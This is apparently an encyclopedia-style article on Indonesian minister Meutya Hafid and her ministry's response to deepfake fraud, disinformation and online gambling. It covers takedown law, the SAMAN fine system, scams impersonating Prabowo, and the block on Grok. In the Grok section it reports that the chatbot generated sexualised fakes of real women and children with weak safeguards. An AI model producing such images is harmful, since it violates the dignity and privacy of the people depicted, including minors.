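# Meutya Hafid on deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud and disinformation

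## The minister, her ministry and its powers over online content

Meutya Hafid is Indonesia's Minister of Communication and Digital Affairs, responsible for the state's response to false and harmful material online. She took the post in October 2024, as tools for faking video and cloning voices became cheap enough for ordinary swindlers. Her ministry can order a platform to delete a post, fine it for refusing, and block an entire service in Indonesia. Her statements on deepfakes, online fraud and disinformation therefore matter more than a politician's usual warnings. Journalists and digital rights groups have steadily criticised how her ministry uses these powers.

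Before entering politics, Hafid was a reporter for the news channel Metro TV. In 2005, armed men in Iraq held her and her cameraman hostage for a week. She later joined Golkar, the ruling party of the Suharto years, and entered the House of Representatives in 2010. From 2019 to 2024 she chaired the commission that oversees defence, foreign affairs and communications. President Prabowo Subianto then appointed her to his first cabinet. She was still minister in mid-November 2026, when critics challenged her to an open debate over the removal of critical posts (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Kerap Takedown Konten Kritis Warga, Meutya Hafid Ditantang Debat Terbuka*).

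Her ministry, known as Komdigi, was the Ministry of Communication and Informatics until Prabowo's government renamed it. It oversees telecommunications, digital policy and online content, and several officials besides Hafid speak for it. Deputy minister Nezar Patria makes many of its statements on AI policy. Alexander Sabar, director general of digital space supervision, usually speaks when the ministry acts against a particular platform. A second deputy, Angga Raka Prabowo (not the president), also issues denials and clarifications. Indonesian headlines tend to attribute all these officials' statements to "Komdigi", so a ministry statement is not necessarily Hafid's.

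The police are a separate body, but Komdigi has its own civil-service investigators. They can order a platform to suspend a social media or bank account for as long as a criminal inquiry requires. They must pass their findings to prosecutors through the police.

### What Article 40 allows

The ministry's authority over content rests on the Electronic Information and Transactions (ITE) Law, which parliament passed in 2008 and amended in 2016 and 2024. According to the preamble to the latest amendment, parts of the law had caused conflicting interpretations and controversy (Republik Indonesia, 2024).

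Article 40 gives the government a general duty to protect the public interest from misuse of electronic information that disturbs public order. It also obliges the government to prevent the spread of prohibited content. The government may cut off access to unlawful content or order a platform to do so. An official note attached to the law defines "cutting off access" broadly enough to include blocking, closing an account and deleting content, so the phrase covers both a takedown demand for one post and an access block on an entire site.

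The 2024 amendment added an order to moderate content that endangers life or health. The official note extends this to any content that can cause people significant material loss, which would arguably include a large enough scam, although the note's examples are suicide and dangerous challenges.

A new Article 40A goes further by letting the government order a company to change its system, for instance by restricting a feature or switching it off in Indonesia. A company that ignores the order faces a written warning, a fine, temporary suspension or an access block. This article may prove more useful for generative AI, because officials can act against the tool rather than each fake it produces.

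Article 40 does not contain the word "disinformation", but Hafid has described it as a duty to protect the public from misinformation and disinformation. VOI's *Komdigi Sidak Meta Office, Demands Transparency in Content Oversight* recorded her remarks, which she made at Meta's Jakarta office in March 2026. Her interpretation is generous, because the power to cut off access applies to content that breaks the law, and most false statements do not. Article 28 of the ITE Law penalises false or misleading information that costs consumers money in an electronic transaction. It also used to penalise knowingly false claims that cause a riot, which the official note specifies must take place in physical space rather than online. Provisions in the new Criminal Code, which also tie false news to unrest, have since replaced that offence. Hafid's interpretation is better supported for health misinformation,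 which she raised on the same visit, since the order to moderate dangerous content fits it fairly well.

Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 prohibits online content that violates legislation, "disturbs the public and disrupts public order", or shows people how to reach prohibited content. The media-monitoring group Remotivi argued in *Tata Kelola Moderasi Konten yang Akuntabel dan Demokratis di Indonesia* (2025) that there is no measurable test for disturbing the public, so officials can interpret it as they like. In Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance*, Masgustian, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada, described interviews in which government bodies defined "terrorism" and "harmful content" differently.

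### From a flagged post to a fine

The ministry enforced its takedown demands through SAMAN, the Content Moderation Compliance System, which Hafid inherited. The decree that created it dates from 18 October 2024, two days before Prabowo took office, according to *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia* (2025), a note by the law firm Makarim & Taira S. On a trip to India with the president in January 2025, Hafid announced that the ministry would apply SAMAN from February. She said she most wanted to protect people, especially children, from pornography, gambling and illegal online loans.

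SAMAN is an online portal. Staff log a report there, verify it and send the platform an order; a platform can also ask to connect its own systems, so that orders arrive automatically. Antara, the state news agency, set out the stages that follow:

1. A takedown order lists the addresses of the posts that the platform must remove.
2. If they stay up, the ministry sends a first warning letter. Removal at this point ends the matter.
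3. With a second warning letter, the platform must commit in writing to pay a fine.
4. A third letter follows, and a platform that still refuses risks an access block.

The platform had 24 hours to act on ordinary content and four hours on urgent content, such as terrorist material. The four-hour limit therefore predates Decree 127 of 2026, the takedown rule that critics attacked that autumn.

The size of a fine depends on the type of content, how many people saw it and how far it might still spread. It also depends on the platform's annual sales, user numbers, stage of warning and compliance rate, meaning the share of flagged content on which it acted. Because the ministry decides what to flag, it influences both the compliance rate and the fine. Global Voices put the maximum at Rp500 million per item, a little over $29,000, which is trivial for a company the size of Meta unless it is fined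 for many items.

The ministry fined X in its second warning on 20 September 2025, and Sabar said that X neither paid nor officially responded by the deadline. The ministry sent a third letter on 8 October, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines*. Such a fine works mainly because the ministry can block a platform that doesn't pay, but blocking X would have punished its Indonesian users as well as the company.

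SAMAN also covered less at first than its reputation suggests. During a pilot year that ended on 28 October 2025, its fines applied to pornography, gambling, terrorism, illegal finance, and illegal food, drugs and cosmetics. The system extended to every kind of prohibited content only after that. So for Hafid's first year in office, the ministry could demand the removal of a political deepfake or a hoax under the 2020 regulation, but SAMAN's fines did not yet cover it. By the ministry's own count, which Databoks published, 2.1 million of the 2.8 million items it blocked between 20 October 2024 and 16 September 2025 concerned gambling.

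The ministry can block an entire service if it defies the ministry's warnings or fails to register with the government as the 2020 regulation requires. Alia Yofira, a researcher at the group Purplecode, told Global Voices that Wikimedia was blocked because it refused to register. The government can also act directly under Article 40 when it judges a service's content unlawful. Hafid's best-known access block, in January 2026, was against the chatbot Grok, which could generate the offending images itself.

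Remotivi's main objection is that users can appeal only after the content has been removed, and that the appeal goes to the institution that ordered the removal. It also argues that the four-hour limit pushes platforms to delete doubtful content before checking it. One participant in Remotivi's discussions added that the government should not restrict free expression by ministerial decree, because nobody can challenge such a decree before the Supreme Court.

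Hafid responded in January 2025 that the government had first studied countries where similar rules had succeeded. The precedents in Antara's report are not very reassuring. One was Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act, which the country's parliament had voted to repeal in 2019. Another was Germany's network enforcement law, with its 24-hour limit. That law mostly concerned how platforms handled complaints from users, whereas Hafid's ministry writes the removal orders itself.

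### Deepfakes, hoaxes and DFK

Three terms recur in the ministry's statements, and officials do not always distinguish between them. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Hoax* (*hoaks* in Indonesian) is the usual official word for any false information, whatever its origin. DFK is a ministry category whose initials stand for the Indonesian words for disinformation, defamation and hatred.

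The people behind deepfake videos of Prabowo offering cash aid wanted fees from viewers rather than political gain. Nezar has put losses from AI-enabled fraud at Rp700 billion, or roughly $40 million. VOI's *Deepfake Losses Reach IDR 700 Billion* reported the figure without explaining how it was calculated.

A hoax need not involve AI. In September 2026 a document circulated that announced a three-day national internet shutdown, and it could have been made with a word processor. Angga Raka Prabowo denied that any such policy existed, according to Ramadhoni (2026) in *Heboh Kabar Pemadaman Internet secara Nasional Selama 3 Hari, Komdigi Tegaskan Hoaks!*.

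DFK is the hardest of the three to define because it combines what the ITE Law treated as separate offences, each with its own test. Defamation required a complaint from the person attacked, and a company or other legal entity could not bring one. The hatred offence protected people on grounds such as race, religion, sex and disability, and did not cover hostility towards a government. A falsehood had to cause a riot or cost consumers money. A post can be labelled DFK without meeting any of these tests.

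The ministry's working criteria are also looser. In *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara* (Hutasoit, 2026), ministry official Mediodecci Lustarini said they include a mismatch with the facts, an attempt to break up national unity, harm, a risk of social conflict, and fear. She also said criticism and differences of opinion were not automatically targets.

Indonesia has no statute specifically on deepfakes, so prosecutors rely on broader laws. Nezar has named the ITE Law, the Personal Data Protection Law and the Criminal Code. Within the ITE Law the closest fit is Article 35, which forbids manipulating electronic information so that it passes for authentic and carries a penalty of up to 12 years in prison. Article 28, which bans false information that costs consumers money, carries up to six. The 2024 amendment kept the ITE Law's offences of obscenity, defamation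 and hatred in force only until the new Criminal Code took effect on 2 January 2026, so a sexual or defamatory deepfake now falls mainly under the Code. New rules have been slow to arrive. The ministry drafted two presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap and one on safety and security, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*. Hafid stressed the urgency of specific AI rules in June 2026, as Antara's *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) reported. Later that month the roadmap regulation was awaiting Prabowo's signature, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Whether he has since signed it is unclear. In September Nezar said the roadmap had been designed and ethics rules were still being prepared, and Antara's *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) did not mention a signature.

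## Scams impersonating Prabowo and other officials, and the campaign against online gambling

In November 2024, a month after Prabowo took office, a deepfake video appeared on Instagram in which he asked who had not yet received aid from him and what they needed. Viewers who wanted the money had to contact a WhatsApp number, where a swindler asked for an "administrative fee" of Rp250,000 to Rp1 million (about $15 to $60), but the aid never came. La Batu and Adhi (2025), in *Indonesians swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes*, reported for the news agency AFP that the scam had swindled people in 20 provinces.

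Police described two cases, which the AFP story partly merges. They announced the first on 23 January 2025, in the Indonesian National Police's *Police Arrest Suspect for Scamming Public via Deepfake* (2025). The suspect was a 29-year-old man from Central Lampung, identified only as AMA. According to police, he used AI to impersonate Prabowo, Vice President Gibran Rakabuming Raka and Sri Mulyani Indrawati, then the finance minister. People who wrote to the number in the video had to register and pay the fee, and AMA kept promising them the money until they paid again. Police counted 11 victims, most of whom transferred between Rp250,000 and Rp1 million. According to headlines collected in the OECD's *Indonesian Police Arrest Fraudster Using AI Deepfake to Impersonate Officials*, he took Rp30 million in four months. That is about Rp2.7 million per victim, so several probably paid more than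 once. Police called it organised crime and said they were still looking for a second suspect, FA.

The second case was bigger and needed less skill. Police announced the arrest of JS, a 25-year-old, on 7 February. The Indonesian National Police's *Deep Fake Scammers with Profit of IDR 65 Million Arrested by the Police* (2025) reports that he searched Instagram for "prabowo give away", downloaded other people's fakes, added captions and a phone number, and posted them to an account with 9,399 followers. Police estimated that he had about 100 victims across 20 provinces, most of them in East Java, Central Java and Papua, and that he made Rp65 million, or roughly Rp650,000 from each.

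Police charged both men under Article 35 of the ITE Law, on manipulated electronic information, and under the Criminal Code's article on fraud. By late April 2025 they had passed both cases to prosecutors, according to the Indonesian National Police's *INP Transfer Deepfake Fraud Case to Prosecutors* (2025). In that announcement, police accused both men of creating the videos, which does not match the earlier account of JS. If JS only copied his videos, his arrest did not stop the people who made them.

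The videos certainly kept coming. La Batu and Adhi found at least 22 TikTok accounts promoting the same scheme, and dozens of the clips were still up after the arrests. One fake of Prabowo handing out money had 7.5 million views. Another account had posted 100 videos since January, most of them deepfakes of the president offering cash. TikTok said it had removed one of the videos and the account behind it, and would remove others that broke its rules. Meta did not answer AFP's questions. (Both companies pay AFP to check facts on their platforms.)

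### The same scam a year later

Komdigi publishes daily hoax reports, which list false claims and briefly explain why each is false. The entry for 1 November 2025 in *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2025) describes a Facebook video in which Prabowo seems to promise the viewer Rp40 million within the hour. When fact-checkers from Mafindo, an Indonesian anti-hoax group, wrote to the uploader to ask how to get the money, the uploader asked for a photo of their identity card. So the swindler was after personal data this time, at least at first, and a victim might not notice the loss for months.

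On 23 January 2026 the ministry listed another, in which Prabowo offered to pay off people's debts and build them houses. According to Komdigi's *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2026), the hoax combined a real photograph of Prabowo opening a petrochemical plant with an added voice. A detection tool rated the voice 93% likely to be AI-generated, and it had given the November video 99.9%. These scores show only how confident the tool is in its own guess. Fact-checkers found stronger evidence when they traced the photograph to its source and saw no such offer on Prabowo's own account.

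Both entries rely on outside fact-checkers, one on Mafindo and the other on the newspaper Kompas. Neither mentions a takedown demand. The entries are useful as a record, but someone who sees the video on Facebook is unlikely to have read a ministry bulletin first.

Scammers have also impersonated other officials. In April 2025 police said they had arrested three suspects over deepfakes of East Java's governor, Khofifah Indar Parawansa, used to advertise motorbikes that did not exist. In June 2026 fake videos showed Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, Sri Mulyani's successor as finance minister. One, which circulated on 19 June, asked people to submit personal data in return for government assistance, and another a week later urged them to register for grants. The Finance Ministry called the grant video a deepfake hoax on Instagram and gave a telephone number for reports, according to *Video of Minister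 Purbaya Urging Public to Register for Grant Assistance* (Nugraha, 2026). In July a deepfake of Yogyakarta's governor spread on WhatsApp and the local government issued a warning, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Yogyakarta Governor Used in Scam* (2026). False offers of aid in Prabowo's name were still common enough in August for the news site Liputan6 to publish a round-up, *Hoaks Catut Nama Prabowo Subianto, dari Pembelian Uang Kuno hingga Bantuan Dana* (2026).

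### What Hafid said about the videos

The Prabowo aid videos, which used the face of the president who appointed Hafid, were the most prominent AI scam of her first months in office, but she appears to have made no public statement about them. There also appears to be no announcement that she demanded their removal, though her staff may have sent platforms orders about individual posts without publicising them.

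The police made most of the public statements. On the day they announced AMA's arrest, cybercrime director Himawan Bayu Aji said that his officers and Komdigi were running "cyber patrols" to find deepfakes, and that one of these patrols had led to the arrest. His officers were also advising the ministry on how to teach the public to recognise fakes. Antara (2025) quoted Himawan as warning that such videos could turn opinion against Prabowo and his administration.

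Nezar usually delivered the ministry's own warnings about deepfakes. An Antara headline attributes a warning about AI-driven scams to "Indonesia", but Antara's summary attributes it to him. He also made the call reported in Antara's *Govt urges digital platforms to provide feature to detect AI content* (2025). In Antara's *Govt expands safeguards for children against deepfakes*, he presented the ministry's plan to protect children from deepfakes through digital literacy, takedowns and new regulation.

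Hafid herself warned parliament in May 2026 that deepfakes threatened national digital resilience. According to Antara (2026), she said the United States had the most deepfake cases in the world, with losses of $2.19 billion. For Indonesia, she cited losses of Rp9.1 trillion (about $515 million), recorded by an anti-scam task force set up with the Financial Services Authority. The two figures are not comparable because the Indonesian one covers all online fraud, not only deepfakes, so a listener could easily have greatly overestimated what deepfakes cost Indonesians.

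### Blocked phone numbers

That hearing was mainly about more ordinary phone scams. Hafid told lawmakers that the ministry had blocked 3,000 phone numbers whose users posed as members of parliament or government officials and asked for donations. It had blocked another 2,500 for general fraud and 13,000 for fake investments, gambling, trading scams and similar schemes. She thought the real number of fraudulent lines was higher because many people never report suspicious calls.

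Hafid did not say that any of these callers used AI. Voice cloning would suit this scam, but a caller with a plausible story can ask for a donation without it, and few people know what their representative sounds like on the phone. The 3,000 numbers are evidence of impersonation, and Hafid warned about deepfakes in a separate part of her remarks.

*Komdigi Tangani 67.578 Konten Penipuan Daring, Aduan Masyarakat Tembus Ratusan Ribu* (Prayoga, 2026) reports the fuller statistics she had by November. The ministry's service for suspicious phone numbers, AduanNomor.id, had received 103,940 reports, including 17,631 of impersonation, 15,292 of scams, and 19,422 of extortion and threats. Its service for bank accounts, CekRekening.id, had received 196,624 reports. The ministry had also dealt with 67,578 items of scam content on social media and websites between 20 October 2024 and 19 November 2026.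 These categories do not separate AI from older methods either.

### The campaign against online gambling

The ministry had removed about 3.7 million gambling sites and posts by 12 July 2026, according to RRI's *Indonesia Records First Decline in Online Gambling Transactions Since 2017*. That is about 55 times as many as those 67,578 items, in a shorter period. Hafid declared gambling her priority from the start, and most of her arguments about removal and punishment come from the campaign against it.

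Within days of Hafid's appointment, police arrested some of the ministry's staff for involvement in online gambling. Hafid met Prabowo on 1 November 2024 and said afterwards that police were free to search the ministry's offices. She ordered employees to cooperate and promised to publish regular figures on closed sites so that people could see if the work slackened. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Minister of Communications and Digital Affairs Committed to Fully Supporting Internal Investigations* (2024) adds that staff now had to attend three roll calls a day and sing the national anthem at each. The ministry had closed 187,000 gambling sites in the government's first ten days, but Hafid declined to call this an achievement while online gambling still existed.

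In May 2025 she was less cautious, urging the police and PPATK, Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, to use AI against cybercrime because criminals were already using it. She said her own ministry used AI, particularly to block access to gambling. "We have no choice," she told officials from both agencies, Antara (2025) reported. She seems to have given no measure of how well the ministry's AI worked.

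On 11 February 2026, Meutya told a meeting of police leaders that the government had removed about 3 million gambling items. Citing PPATK, she said gambling transactions had fallen from Rp300 trillion to Rp150 trillion. She credited her ministry and the police jointly, according to investortrust.id's *Meutya Hafid* (2026).

PPATK's figures show a smaller fall. Its *Laporan Analisis Strategis Transaksi Keuangan Mencurigakan untuk Mencegah Dampak Sosial Judi Online* (2025) gives Rp359.8 trillion for 2024 and Rp286.8 trillion for 2025, a drop of 20%. Hafid's lower number most likely comes from a press conference she attended in November 2025. VOI's *PPATK* (2025) reported that PPATK's head, Ivan Yustiavandana, announced a 57% decrease there, from Rp359 trillion in 2024 to Rp155 trillion by the third quarter of 2025. This compared nine months of 2025 with all of 2024. A full-year figure existed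 by the time Hafid spoke in February, since the foreword to PPATK's report is dated 10 January.

If PPATK's totals are consistent with each other, online gambling transactions came to about Rp131 trillion in the last three months of 2025, more than in the whole first half of the year. PPATK's count of gamblers fell from 9.7 million in 2024 to 3.1 million in the first half of 2025, then rose to 12.3 million by the end of the year.

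PPATK recorded Rp86.8 trillion in the first half of 2026, 12.9% less than in the same months of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be roughly half the 2024 level, so Hafid's claim may still come true a year late, although the 2025 figures also looked good halfway through the year.

The number of transactions, meanwhile, has gone up steeply:

| Period | Value of transactions | Number of transactions | Average |
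|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rp359.8 trillion | 209.6 million | Rp1.7 million |
| 2025 | Rp286.8 trillion | 422.1 million | Rp680,000 |
| January to June 2026 | Rp86.8 trillion | 467.3 million | Rp186,000 |

Gamblers and operators made more transactions in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. PPATK attributes this to operators switching to smaller, more frequent payments to avoid detection, RRI reported. A fall in value is still welcome, particularly if people are losing less, but it is weaker evidence that fewer people are gambling.

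The ministry's removals may have contributed to the fall, and PPATK lists site blocking among the causes of the decline in early 2025. But it gives more attention to its own decision, in May 2025, to suspend transactions on dormant bank accounts, which gambling operators had been using to move money. According to VOI, gambling deposits then fell from 33 million to 7 million. PPATK noted that the ministry had blocked 1.3 million gambling items by late April 2025. The total reached 2.1 million by mid-September and about 3 million by February 2026, a fairly steady pace. Gambling fell sharply and then rebounded during the same months, so something other than the number of removals must have driven most of that change.

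### Hafid's case for prosecution

In the February speech, Hafid told police leaders that closing sites without enforcing the law deters nobody, and she credited the progress on gambling to prevention and enforcement together. She also asked for closer coordination before Ramadan, when digital fraud usually increases.

She applied the same argument to scams on 24 November 2026, after the authorities uncovered a fraud syndicate in Manila with 141 Indonesian suspects. Indonesia had brought 139 of them home, and the other two were still facing proceedings in the Philippines. Speaking at Jakarta's main airport, Hafid said the authorities had to pursue the perpetrators and their networks as well as cut off their access. Prayoga (2026) reports in *Meutya Dorong Penindakan Pelaku Scamming, Pemblokiran Akses Saja Tak Cukup* that she said the swindlers had misused the identities and insignia of state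 institutions to win people's trust. She did not attribute this to deepfakes. She also said that digital crime always begins with physical crime. That is hard to reconcile with the case of JS, who, according to police, needed little more than an Instagram account and a phone number.

Still, her main point is persuasive. Blocking a site does its operator little harm, since they can open another, and many seem to, given the ministry's ever-growing totals. A blocked phone number is also easy to replace. An arrest does the criminal much more harm.

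Arrests are scarce. RRI's report on gambling lists the 3.7 million removals alongside 27 criminal investigations, which arose from PPATK's work with the police. In those investigations, police blocked Rp255.8 billion in 5,961 accounts and seized a further Rp142 billion, but anyone running a small gambling site could still reasonably expect never to be investigated. Similarly, police arrested two men over the Prabowo scam, but AFP's reporters kept finding the same videos on TikTok. Hafid's emphasis on networks is therefore more promising than prosecution in general, since arresting a copier like JS does little to stop the people he copies from.

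Her argument also places much of the burden on the police and prosecutors, but some critics want the ministry itself to do more. In October 2026 a civil society coalition, Jagalah Warga, pressed the ministry to strengthen consumer protection against digital scams and proposed an independent mediator, according to CNN Indonesia's *Masyarakat Masih Dibayangi Scam, Komdigi Diminta Perkuat Perlindungan* (2026). Mediation would be for people who have already lost money, whom blocking and prosecution may not help. The ministry has also sought help from platforms, and in mid-2026 it agreed to form a joint team with Meta against gambling spam, according to Juwita's *Govt joins forces with Meta in ramped-up crackdown on bot-driven gambling spam* (2026).

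### How much of the fraud involves AI

AI probably features in only a small share of fraud in Indonesia, at least of the fraud that people report. The Financial Services Authority counted 1,379 cases of financial fraud using AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Financial Scams Surge in Indonesia, Over 1,300 Cases Reported*. They included deepfakes, cloned voices and supposed AI trading robots. Reports of all kinds of scams had reached nearly 670,000 by August 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Scam Kian Marak, Hampir 670 Ribu Penipuan Dilaporkan Hingga Agustus* (2026). The periods may not match exactly, but on these figures AI featured in about one report in 500.

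That is surely an undercount, because victims may never learn that a voice was cloned, and someone who loses Rp250,000 may not bother to complain. But even if the regulator missed nine out of ten AI cases, the share would be only about 2%.

AI-enabled fraud's share of all online fraud could be larger when measured in money. Nezar's estimate of Rp700 billion in losses from AI-enabled fraud would be about 8% of the Rp9.1 trillion that Hafid gave for all online fraud, if the two figures cover similar periods. But his estimate is difficult to reconcile with the regulator's count of 1,379 cases. Together they imply an average loss of around Rp500 million per case, hundreds of times what JS took from a typical victim. Either a few very large frauds account for most of the total or the two figures cover different things, so it is safer not to rely on Nezar's estimate.

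Mafindo's fact-checkers give a more alarming impression. Its co-founder Aribowo Sasmito told AFP in early 2025 that his team was finding new deepfake scams every week and that the fakes were getting harder to recognise. Its chair, Septiaji Eko Nugroho, has said that deepfakes are growing rapidly in Indonesia and are often used for online fraud. Both statements may well be true even if AI isn't behind much of the fraud, since deepfakes can often be used for fraud and still account for a small share of it. Mafindo also looks mainly at what circulates in public, where a single deepfake of the president can collect millions of views, while a fraudulent phone call leaves nothing for fact-checkers to find.

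## The Grok block and the Meta inspection

Hafid's toughest action against deepfakes was against sexual images, not scams. In January 2026 her ministry blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised fakes of real women and children. Two months later she arrived unannounced at Meta's Jakarta office to demand that the company act on more of the harmful content its users post. The block led to written commitments within three weeks, but the visit produced only vaguer ones, and the ministry was still complaining about Meta seven months later.

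### The block on Grok

Users of Musk's social network X can ask Grok questions for free or tag it in a post. In summer 2025 xAI added an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" that could produce adult content. Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes manipulated images of women in bikinis or sexually explicit poses, and others involving children.

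Before the block, Sabar, Hafid's director general, said the ministry's first checks had found no adequate safeguards in Grok against pornography made from people's photos, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. He treated such pornography as a violation of privacy and of a person's right to their own image.

In the days before the block, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying users. That presumably reduced the number of fakes, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026).

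The ministry cut off access to Grok on Saturday 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had sent notices to X and xAI, whose replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. In her statement, Hafid called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights, dignity and security. Antara News (2026) reported that she also described them as "digital-based violence". Her ministry summoned X to explain the harm Grok was causing and present concrete technical measures against it.

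The ministry's legal basis was Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which critics dislike for its vague ban on content that disturbs the public. Hafid did not need that clause here, because pornography is already illegal in Indonesia and the wrong she described depends on whether the person pictured consented, not on whether an official finds the image disturbing. This makes the Grok block much easier to defend than most action against DFK. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that experts thought government action was probably inevitable because such images had become so easy to make.

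The block mainly hurt people who used Grok for something harmless, since they lost access to the whole chatbot. It also did not affect fakes that users had already saved or posted elsewhere.

### The terms for restoring access

Sabar announced on 31 January that the ministry would restore access on conditions, after X Corp, the company that runs X, gave it a written commitment. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) summarises what the company said it had done:

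- strengthened its technical safeguards
- limited certain features
- tightened its internal policies and enforcement
- set up procedures for responding to incidents.

Indonesia began restoring access to Grok on 1 February. X Corp's commitment was "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", Sabar said, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). Malaysia's regulator had set a condition that was stricter, at least as worded, saying Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place.

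In her 11 February speech to police leaders, Hafid said that regional and global representatives of the platform had come to Indonesia a few days after the block. She said they had agreed to change the algorithm and apply geotagging specific to Indonesia, investortrust.id reported.

Neither measure appears in MLex's summary of the written terms, but the two accounts may be compatible because "limits on certain features" could cover both measures. Geotagging usually means attaching a location to a photo or post, but Hafid probably meant that Grok would recognise users in Indonesia and apply stricter limits to them. Those limits would not stop someone in another country from making a fake of an Indonesian woman, or someone in Jakarta from using a VPN to appear to be abroad. "Changing the algorithm" is vaguer and could mean that Grok refuses more requests or that X shows the resulting images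 to fewer people.

According to investortrust.id, Hafid also told the police leaders that the government had blocked pornographic content from Grok. But her January statement, reproduced by the parliamentary library (Perpustakaan DPR, 2026), announced a cut-off of the whole application.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the changes. Hafid cited no test in the February speech, as investortrust.id reported it. A fairly simple test would be to have people in Indonesia ask Grok to undress photos of consenting adults, then repeat the requests through a foreign connection. Without a test like this, the public knows what X promised but not whether Grok now refuses such requests.

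### The visit to Meta's office

Hafid went to Meta's office on 4 March 2026. Sabar and officials from the State Intelligence Agency and the National Cyber and Encryption Agency went with her, according to VOI and to MLex's *Meta gets stern warning after surprise Indonesia inspection over illegal content* (2026). Hafid said she had come because Meta had not responded adequately when the authorities repeatedly contacted it. She complained of gambling, disinformation, slander and hate speech on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Content in the last three categories, known as DFK, threatened Indonesians' lives, she said, "but Meta casually allows it", as Khalisha (2026) reported in *Indonesia confronts Meta over compliance*.

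Hafid demanded that Meta be transparent about its algorithms and open about how it moderates content, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Communications Minister Demands Transparency from Meta Over Algorithms* (2026). The first demand is reasonable, since Meta's algorithms help determine how many people see a false cure or a fake investment, and outsiders have little means of checking. But she does not seem to have specified what data or documents would satisfy her, which makes it hard to judge whether Meta has complied.

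The ministry issued a "stern warning" the next day. It also gave Meta a deadline for improvement, though the police account of the visit doesn't specify how long Meta had. Meta's Indonesian staff had to take the demands to global headquarters, so the staff present for Hafid's surprise visit probably didn't have the authority to agree to them.

Deepfakes do not feature in the main reports of the visit. They are relevant only indirectly, as one form of the scams and disinformation that Hafid wanted Meta to remove.

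### What the 28.47% figure measures

The ministry's main evidence was Meta's compliance rate of 28.47%, which was one of the lowest of any social media platform in Indonesia by the ministry's count. The rate covers only content that the ministry flagged, and the share of all harmful content that Meta removed is unknown.

Reports differ on what content the ministry counted. Khalisha describes official notifications about illegal or harmful content in general. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia gives Meta 'stern warning' over disinformation* (2026) links the figure to gambling and disinformation, while the police account mentions health misinformation and scams. The difference matters because a gambling advert is plainly illegal in Indonesia, but a moderator may need to investigate a health claim before deciding whether it is false.

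The ministry does not appear to have published the number of notices behind Meta's 28.47% compliance rate. Acting on 39 of 137 notices would give that rate, as would acting on 28,470 of 100,000. The ministry has released counts by platform before, so the total is unlikely to be confidential. Databoks, for example, published the ministry's figure of 94,004 gambling items on Meta's services between October 2024 and September 2025.

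A larger problem is that the rate counts every demand as justified. If Meta leaves a post up because it breaks no law, its rate falls by as much as if it had ignored a scam. Global Voices reported that in June 2025 several accounts on X received notices that their posts, which criticised the government, violated Indonesian law. A platform that resisted such notices would score lower on the ministry's measure.

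Still, unjustified demands are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Gambling made up three-quarters of what the ministry blocked in Hafid's first eleven months. If the ministry's notices to Meta had a similar mix, Meta could have refused every demand not about gambling and still complied with about 75% of the total. The mix may well have been different, because most of the gambling items were websites rather than social media posts. The ministry could settle this by publishing separate compliance rates for gambling, scams and disinformation.

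Meta's own figures make it look much more active. In one transparency report, issued since the ministry became Komdigi, Meta says it restricted access to over 27 million items in Indonesia. Most were gambling content that it restricted without waiting for a report, because local law required it to. Only about 24,000 of the items, involving gambling and regulated goods, followed reports from Komdigi. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so the compliance rate probably leaves out nearly all of Meta's work against gambling. But Meta's total doesn't show how much it missed.

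### Meta's reply in March

Meta did not publicly dispute the figure on the day. Berni Moestafa, its head of public policy for Indonesia, thanked Hafid for coming and said the company had committed to following up on their discussion, according to VOI's *Meta Promises to Improve Content Moderation on its Platform*. He gave no target or date in the remarks VOI quoted.

Later that month Hafid met Rafael Frankel, Meta's regional director of public policy. They discussed health misinformation and financial scams, and Hafid repeated that every platform had to comply with Indonesian rules, according to MLex's *Meta holds compliance talks with Indonesia minister after office inspection* (2026).

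### The dispute over gambling comments

The argument resumed in June over gambling operators who were flooding other people's comment sections with advertisements. On 29 June Sabar said the ministry would summon Meta. Panji (2026), in *Govt to Summon Meta Over Online Gambling Promotion Spam*, reported his figures for 1 to 28 June:

| Where the ministry acted | Gambling items |
|---|---|
| Websites | 111,279 |
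| YouTube | 4,579 |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 4,549 |
| X | 622 |
| All sources, including others | 126,180 |

Sabar said Meta had the largest number, but YouTube's was slightly higher, and Meta accounted for under 4% of the total. These figures count only what the ministry acted on, and it struggles to act on spam comments, so Meta's real share of the problem could be much bigger.

Hafid met Meta the next day and announced a joint team against the spam. She said that spam comments in the previous two weeks were 128% above the January to June average, according to RRI's *Govt Agrees to Form a Team to Eradicate Online Gambling Spam* (2026). The report does not give that average.

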